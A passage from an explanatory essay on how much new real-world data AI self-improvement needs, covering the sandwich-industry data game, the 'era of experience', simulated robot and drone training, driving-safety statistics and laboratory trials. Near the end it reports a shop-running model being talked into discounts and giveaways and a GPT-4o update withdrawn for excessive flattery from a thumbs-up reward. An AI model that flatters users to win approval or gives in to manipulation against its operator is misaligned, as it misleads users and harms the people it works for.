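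Forethought worries more that companies won't share their data because a competitor could benefit. An AI company could pay them more than the data is worth to them, or train a separate model for each one. Forethought uses a hypothetical sandwich industry to show why even generous offers might fail. Makers of bread, butter and cheese earn $1 each. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the company that held out is now indispensable and takes $4 of it. When all three sell, at least one of them gets $3 or less, and would earn more by holding out.

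Reed expects collecting the data to take longer. In an interview with Transformer, he imagined every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He thought researchers would need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that expertise is already scarce and that if developers rush, "you'll just produce slop." To train models to resist malicious instructions, for example, he needs people who are very good at attacking them, and there are few to hire.

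Tom Davidson of Forethought expects money to solve such problems, and spending on outside data has already risen to billions of dollars a year. According to Transformer, both sides accept that new methods are needed and that some experiments will always take years. They disagree about whether the transformation would begin within months of automating AI research or five or even twenty years later.

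### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton take a position between the two. They agree with Reed that agents have to learn from the consequences of their actions, but they expect agents to collect enormous amounts of this data themselves. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another hundred million.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that an agent learn continuously for months or years and get its rewards from things it can measure. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. If an expert instead rewards whatever looks promising, the agent can't discover a good idea that the expert underrates. People can still supply the reward if they judge the result, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it rather than predicting its taste from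 the recipe. Users' satisfaction could also determine how the agent weighs different measurements, so that a little human feedback would guide a lot of trial and error.

Such an agent would still generate much of its own data. It would build a world model, a network that predicts the results of its actions, and use it to try out plans. The predicted outcomes would be self-made data, but the agent would keep correcting the model against what happened in the world. Claim (a), that most useful training data will be self-made, could then be true by volume, while claim (c), that general systems will need little new data from outside, would be false. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that it would have needed experiments to learn better. They also expect real-world trials, such as those for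 new drugs, to act as a "natural brake" on self-improvement.

Silver and Sutton have since emphasized different parts of this plan. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs and is valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* describes world models as the core of his vision. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, and call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximation of the world. This is partly a claim about storage capacity, since a system too small to hold everything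 relevant has to keep collecting data and replacing what it knows with whatever matters now.

### From simulation to real machines

Robots are the best test of how far a simulator can replace the world. A few equations describe how rigid objects move, so a computer can generate practice with little computation, but the simulator may not capture details such as sticking joints and blurred camera images. Developers therefore randomly vary friction, weight, lighting and other details during training. A controller that works in thousands of slightly different simulated worlds may also work in the real one, as if it were another variation.

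In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, with the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A separate program worked out which turns to make. The real hand finished 60 per cent of moderately scrambled cubes and 20 per cent of the hardest ones. Simulated practice took the place of data from the real world, but it required a great deal of compute.

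In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained a racing drone mostly in simulation and used a small amount of real flight data to correct the simulator's errors. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. Its developers had also improved their method for using its sensor data to learn how it moved.

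Handling everyday objects is harder to simulate because cloth folds and fingers slip. Abhiram Maddukuri and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding simulated examples to real ones improved robots' performance on real tasks by an average of 38 per cent. In that work, simulation supplemented the scarce real data but did not replace it.

Self-driving cars face a limit that better learning can't remove. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who attribute the decades of development largely to safety, which restricts how fast developers can go through each round of testing. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a simulator in February 2026 that can generate rare events such as tornadoes, and said its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on their own. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how much driving it takes to prove a car safe. American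 drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were equally dangerous, the chance of its covering *m* miles without a death would be

e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × m)

A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even a car that learned to drive perfectly in 20 hours would therefore have to cover that distance without a death before anyone could be 95 per cent confident, from deaths alone, that it was safer than people. Developers can get earlier evidence from minor crashes, but they still have to collect it on real roads. Teenagers get a licence after a short test partly because there are records of millions of teenagers before them.

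### Mathematics, software, laboratories and people

The need for outside data varies with what can check the work.

| Kind of task | What can stand in for the world | What the stand-in misses | Wait for a real verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker | Which theorems are worth proving | Usually seconds |
| Software | Tests, or an existing program to imitate | Whether the code suits its users and maintainers | Minutes for tests, weeks or months for users |
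| Laboratory science | Physical simulations, or models trained on past experiments | Effects absent from the theory or the past data | Hours to years |
| Dealing with people | Models of people based on their past behaviour | New preferences, and people who change tactics | Seconds for a click, years for a career |

In mathematics, a system can check a practically unlimited number of answers inside the data centre. Software is similar when good tests exist. Developers also have models rebuild existing programs and compare the copy's behaviour with the original's, but a new kind of program has no original to compare it with.

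In laboratory science, past experiments can sometimes replace new ones. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over five decades. It also learned from its own predictions for about 350,000 other proteins, which made up roughly three-quarters of its training examples. It could not have made those predictions without first learning from the laboratory structures.

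Where no such record exists, the system has to wait for results. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory to make protein production cheaper. The laboratory tested over 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the cost fell by 40 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used nearly 150 rollouts for every mixture the laboratory tested. More robots would allow more tests in each round, but wouldn't make cells grow faster. Tests on people take longer still. In 2025, Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a lung drug it had designed with AI, in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. A system that needed the result of each such trial to design the next could learn from only four a year, however much compute it had.

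Language models can simulate people's answers to familiar questions fairly accurately. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model's answers matched the participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. But this still required about 2,000 hours of conversation with real people, and survey answers are easier to predict than how someone will behave in a negotiation.

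An AI model that makes money in a simulated business can lose it in a real one. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, built a simulated vending-machine business in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned $500 into nearly $1,600 on average. In spring 2025, the two companies let the same model run a real shop in Anthropic's office, and the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800 in a month. Employees talked the model into giving discounts and selling metal cubes below cost. The two businesses differed in other ways, so customers don't explain the whole gap. Later versions with better tools mostly made money, but one at the Wall Street Journal lost over $1,000 after journalists persuaded it to give things away.

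Real feedback from people can also mislead a system. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this might have contributed. So Goodhart's law applies to commercial products as well as laboratory experiments, at least when companies train on quick reactions. Better evidence, such as whether someone's finances improved after they took a model's advice, may take years to arrive. To learn from it, the system would have to remember what it had advised and why.
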